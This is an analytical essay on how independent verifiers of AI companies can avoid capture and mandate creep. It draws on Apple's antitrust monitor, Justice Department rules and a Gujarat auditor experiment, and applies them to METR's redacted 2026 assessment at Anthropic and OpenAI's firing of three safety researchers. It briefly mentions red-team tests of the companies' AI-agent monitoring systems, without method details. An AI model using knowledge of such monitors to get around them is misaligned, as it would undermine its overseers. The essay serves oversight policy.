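An AI verifier will often work inside a single company, so the monitors that courts and regulators have placed in companies are a closer precedent than observers in Sinai. Companies tend to fear that such a monitor will keep finding new things to investigate, while their critics fear capture, in which a verifier comes to serve the party it checks. Most of the evidence on mandate growth comes from American law enforcement, and the best evidence on capture comes from an experiment with factory auditors in India.

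### Apple and its monitor

In July 2013 a federal judge in New York, Denise Cote, ruled that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise the price of e-books. Her injunction that September required the company to have an outside monitor for two years. He was to review Apple's antitrust policies and training and recommend improvements. If he came across evidence that Apple was breaking the law, he had to give it to the government.

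Cote appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, in October. He soon asked to interview Apple's top executives and directors. Apple replied that he had nothing to review yet, because the injunction required him to assess its policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment. It accused him of conducting a roving investigation. It also objected to his rate of $1,100 an hour, the 15% administrative fee his firm added, and the cost of the antitrust lawyer who assisted him. His first invoice, for about two weeks of work, was $138,432. Bromwich told the court that Apple had given him far less access than he had received in his other monitorships.

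Apple asked the courts to suspend the monitor while it appealed. Cote refused in January 2014, and the federal appeals court in New York refused the next month. But the appeals judges read the monitor's remit narrowly. He could check whether Apple had a suitable compliance programme and had explained it to its staff, but not whether the staff were obeying antitrust law. He could demand documents and interviews only on subjects relevant to those checks. The government's lawyers had accepted this reading in court, and the judges treated their statement as a formal commitment.

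The judges settled the dispute sensibly by letting Bromwich keep his access and limiting what he could use it for. He had good reason to want interviews, because a monitor can't tell from reading a policy whether executives take it seriously, but an interview with a director can easily stray into other business.

In May 2015 the appeals court also refused to disqualify Bromwich, although it criticised him for filing a statement supporting the government's side. Cote ended the monitorship on schedule that October. The Justice Department had told her that Apple never really cooperated with Bromwich but had greatly improved its compliance programme.

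Apple made its complaints about the monitor within weeks, before he had written a report, though the case is often described as one of a monitor who overreached. Nobody can know how far he would have gone without the court's ruling. A company that resents any oversight would complain early even if the monitor stayed within his mandate.

### The Justice Department's rules

In the United States, most company monitors come from settlements with prosecutors rather than from trials. The company avoids prosecution or conviction by promising to reform, and it pays a monitor to check that it does. This arrangement became a scandal in 2007, when a federal prosecutor chose his former boss, John Ashcroft, to monitor a maker of artificial joints for fees the company estimated at $28 million to $52 million. The Justice Department has revised its rules on monitors repeatedly since then.

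| Date | Memorandum | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | Morford | A monitor's duties should be no broader than needed to reduce the risk of repeated misconduct. A committee vets candidates. |
| May 2010 | Grindler | Settlements should explain what role the department will play in disputes between a company and its monitor. |
| October 2018 | Benczkowski | Prosecutors should weigh a monitor's benefits against its cost and burden, and many cases won't need one. |
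| October 2021 and September 2022 | Monaco | The department drops any presumption against monitors, but tells prosecutors to keep them on task and on budget. |
| May 2025 | Galeotti | Prosecutors must tailor the scope to the misconduct, cap hourly rates and approve a budget. The company, the monitor and the government meet at least twice a year. |

The 2010 change followed complaints from companies to Congress's auditors about how much monitors did and charged. Like the ruling on Apple, the rules are based on the assumption that a monitor is more likely to do too much than too little. But they reflect what companies complained about, which doesn't show how often monitors exceeded their mandates. Companies notice unnecessary interviews because they pay by the hour, but the customers who would be hurt by a missed fraud don't know when a monitor skips an interview that was needed.

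The department's view of monitors has also changed with the administration. The first Trump administration discouraged their use, the Biden administration revived it, and the 2025 memorandum came with a review of existing monitorships that let the department narrow some and end others early. A budget cap protects a company from an expensive monitor, but officials who dislike monitors can also easily use it to weaken one.

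Two of these rules would suit AI evaluators. Regular meetings of all three sides would reveal disputes over scope before they became lawsuits. The 2008 memorandum also required the company to promise not to employ the monitor for at least a year after the monitorship ended, so that the monitor wouldn't write a favorable report in the hope of being hired.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Courts and prosecutors choose or approve the monitors described so far. The contracts that Anthropic and OpenAI have signed with evaluators are closer to a system that the Indian state of Gujarat used to control factory pollution. Gujarat required plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and sent a report to the state pollution board, but the plant chose and paid the auditor.

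Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement over two years, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the pollution board and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
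- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a few weeks. The researchers called these repeat measurements back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

Even a modest rate of back-checks makes lying risky. If engineers repeat one in five readings at random, they have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of ten readings that an auditor invented (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

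The old system was badly corrupted. Its auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59% actually did. Suspiciously many reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't.

Honest reporting also led plants under the new system to cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution followed a bell curve, this would move a plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. The biggest polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them.

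Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They told the truth about the plants that the researchers had assigned to them but kept understating the pollution of the plants that had hired them. This is the most important finding for AI, because it means that the problem in Gujarat was who chose and paid the auditors, not a shortage of honest people.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. A reformer who copied only the central payment might get much less of the benefit. The experiment also doesn't show that randomness always improves enforcement. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same economists doubled the number of official inspections at some plants, assigning the extra ones at random. Compliance rose only slightly. They estimated that inspections of plants the regulator chose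 cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. Together, the experiments suggest that the inspected party shouldn't choose its inspector, but that an independent inspector should have some freedom to choose where to look.

### What METR saw and could not publish

METR's recent work at Anthropic is the best test so far of whether an AI evaluator gains or loses scope. Its access has clearly grown. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The second project involved about nine times as much work and addressed a more sensitive question.

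In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of its access, which included scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, internal forecasts and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR considered relevant.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share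 its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of possible bottlenecks in development. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was withheld, but METR says it mentions every redaction that mattered to its conclusions in either the table or the text.

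The missing estimates of algorithmic progress would also have helped anyone drafting a limit on training compute, because the public estimates differ widely. METR has seen a leading company's own figures but can't share them.

Readers can check the benchmark evidence, but it doesn't settle the question. Anthropic's scores on a combined index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes.

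The most important finding for the future is even harder to check because the details are redacted. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so the hidden pages might not convince readers.

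Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

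His argument about the roadmap is good, and it applies to any verifier that studies how AI research accelerates. But it only justifies keeping the evidence from competitors. A government body or a second evaluator could read the full report in confidence and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask for the report and subpoena it if necessary.

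The redactions do not breach the terms Anthropic announced in October, which allow it to remove only narrowly defined kinds of information. McCandlish explained that this assessment began earlier and is separate from the embedded evaluations. Reports under the newer terms should therefore contain more evidence. If they don't, that will suggest Anthropic is interpreting "narrowly defined" loosely.

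Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also removed a planned check from METR's mandate midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have covered how the company divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but METR had nobody to appeal to. Apple, by contrast, complained about its monitor's interviews for two years and still had to go through a court.

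### Signs that METR has kept its independence

METR has criticized Anthropic's risk reporting, whereas a captured auditor would have given the company a clean report, as Gujarat's auditors gave the plants. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's evidence included a staff survey that METR thought revealed little about the level of risk, partly because the sample was too small. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR far more access.

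METR also reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but the private version added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

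The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" matters because a safety rule can depend on a round number like a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's overall conclusion that the public report "understates the level of acceleration". Only someone who had read both versions could have found this, so the access was worth having even with the redactions.

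These criticisms are good evidence of METR's honesty, but they may not show how it would treat a finding that could seriously hurt Anthropic, such as that the company had hidden a dangerous incident. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the November report appeared, and some investors may have been pleased to read that its models were improving twice as fast as before.

METR pointed out that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The review was a reasonable response, but the Justice Department's rule would have prevented the conflict more simply. An evaluator could ask every company it assesses to promise not to recruit the evaluator's staff for a year afterwards. The companies might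 resist, because they most want to hire the people best able to assess their models.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A verifier inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to talk to it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had parted ways the previous week with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Its research leaders wrote in a note, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The leaders added that the breach went beyond what the three had described in public, and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

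Two of the researchers link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the only reason the company gave him, and only verbally, was the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. His job included working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and the three researchers' open letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute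 over AI risks* (2026).

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives more of the company's side. OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to that person to disappear. A week later the company dismissed all three. They told the newspaper they never received a written explanation of what information they had allegedly mishandled.

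Outsiders can't judge who is right. One would expect someone leaking secrets to use disappearing messages, but many people who work in security use them routinely. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and employers seldom do. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observes that most outside commentators believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record, while people at the company didn't comment. A poor record is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show what happened on those phones.

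The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI was justified. An engineer who reads that a colleague was fired over how he talked to METR, but not what he did wrong, will probably tell evaluators as little as possible. Anthropic's approach is somewhat safer for staff. It has told them to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architecture, so they at least know which subjects to avoid. A written rule like this protects the company's secrets and shields honest employees from later accusations.

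Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from METR, but the company continued to work with it. On 22 October, OpenAI and METR announced the results of a three-week test of the company's monitoring systems, though METR said that OpenAI had redacted some findings. In November, the company signed METR up for its embedded assessments. These came with tight rules on contact with staff, which gave the company firmer control over whom its evaluators could hear from.

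### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for risk assessments. METR's *Featured Research* discloses that it does accept free model access and tokens (the units in which companies charge for model use) from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. At Anthropic, it used the tokens mostly to analyse data. Free tokens give METR much less incentive to favour a company than a fee would, because it could buy its own.

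Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025.

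A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic appears not to meet that standard. Suppose the evaluation earns Accenture $20 million a year and its other business with Anthropic earns $200 million. A harsh report would put at risk business worth ten times as much as the evaluation, and the partners who stood to lose that money might not be the ones writing the report. Financial auditors have faced this conflict for decades, and American law now bars them from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

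In its defence, Anthropic has acknowledged that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting, and it was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. A large consultancy can also supply many more people than a nonprofit. Faculty's staff may well do careful work, but some of Gujarat's auditors presumably did too when the researchers were paying them.

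### How far the factory experiment applies

AI companies choose their evaluators, as plants in Gujarat chose their auditors, and some AI companies also pay theirs. This similarity is a strong reason to worry about cheap, routine audits by firms that compete for clients. The White House Accord could create a market for such audits, because each of its six signatories will choose its own auditor.

The experiment is less informative about METR, whose reputation and donations depend on its credibility with outsiders. METR reached its own conclusions at Anthropic and published them, but readers couldn't see most of its reasons. That is a different problem from false reporting, and paying METR from a central pool would not let readers see more of those reasons.

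Back-checks would be harder too. An engineer can return to a chimney with the same instrument and get nearly the same reading. But if a second team studied Anthropic and estimated a speed-up of 1.4 times instead of 2, its estimate would still be within METR's stated range, so the difference wouldn't show that either team had been dishonest. Back-checks would work better on narrow questions, such as whether a monitor was running on a particular day or how many records in a sample contain a particular kind of misbehaviour.

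Gujarat also had a regulator that could penalise the dirtiest plants, which helps explain why honest reports led to lower emissions. American AI companies face no comparable regulator. An evaluator's report can embarrass them, but even an honest one might not change how they train their models.

| Remedy in Gujarat | Nearest equivalent for AI by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | None. The companies choose their evaluators. In the EU, the Commission can appoint its own experts, though not at random. |
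| Payment from a central pool | Partial. METR and Transluce take no fee from the companies they assess, but no common fund exists, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly. |
| Fixed fee | Partial. OpenAI offered its testers in 2025 payment that didn't depend on their findings. |
| Back-checks of a random sample | None that the companies have announced. |
| Higher pay for accurate readings | None. |

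Random assignment would be difficult while so few groups can assess a frontier model. If there were only four, and one already had business with the company, the draw would be among three. All three would need clearance to see the company's secrets before the draw. Even without a lottery, a body outside the companies could choose the verifier, as Lee and Hedlin propose.

Back-checks would be easier to start. Anthropic could let a second evaluator re-examine a random tenth of the evidence behind METR's next report, including the redacted parts, and publish whether it agreed. Few additional people would learn the company's secrets, and readers would no longer have to rely on METR's word alone.
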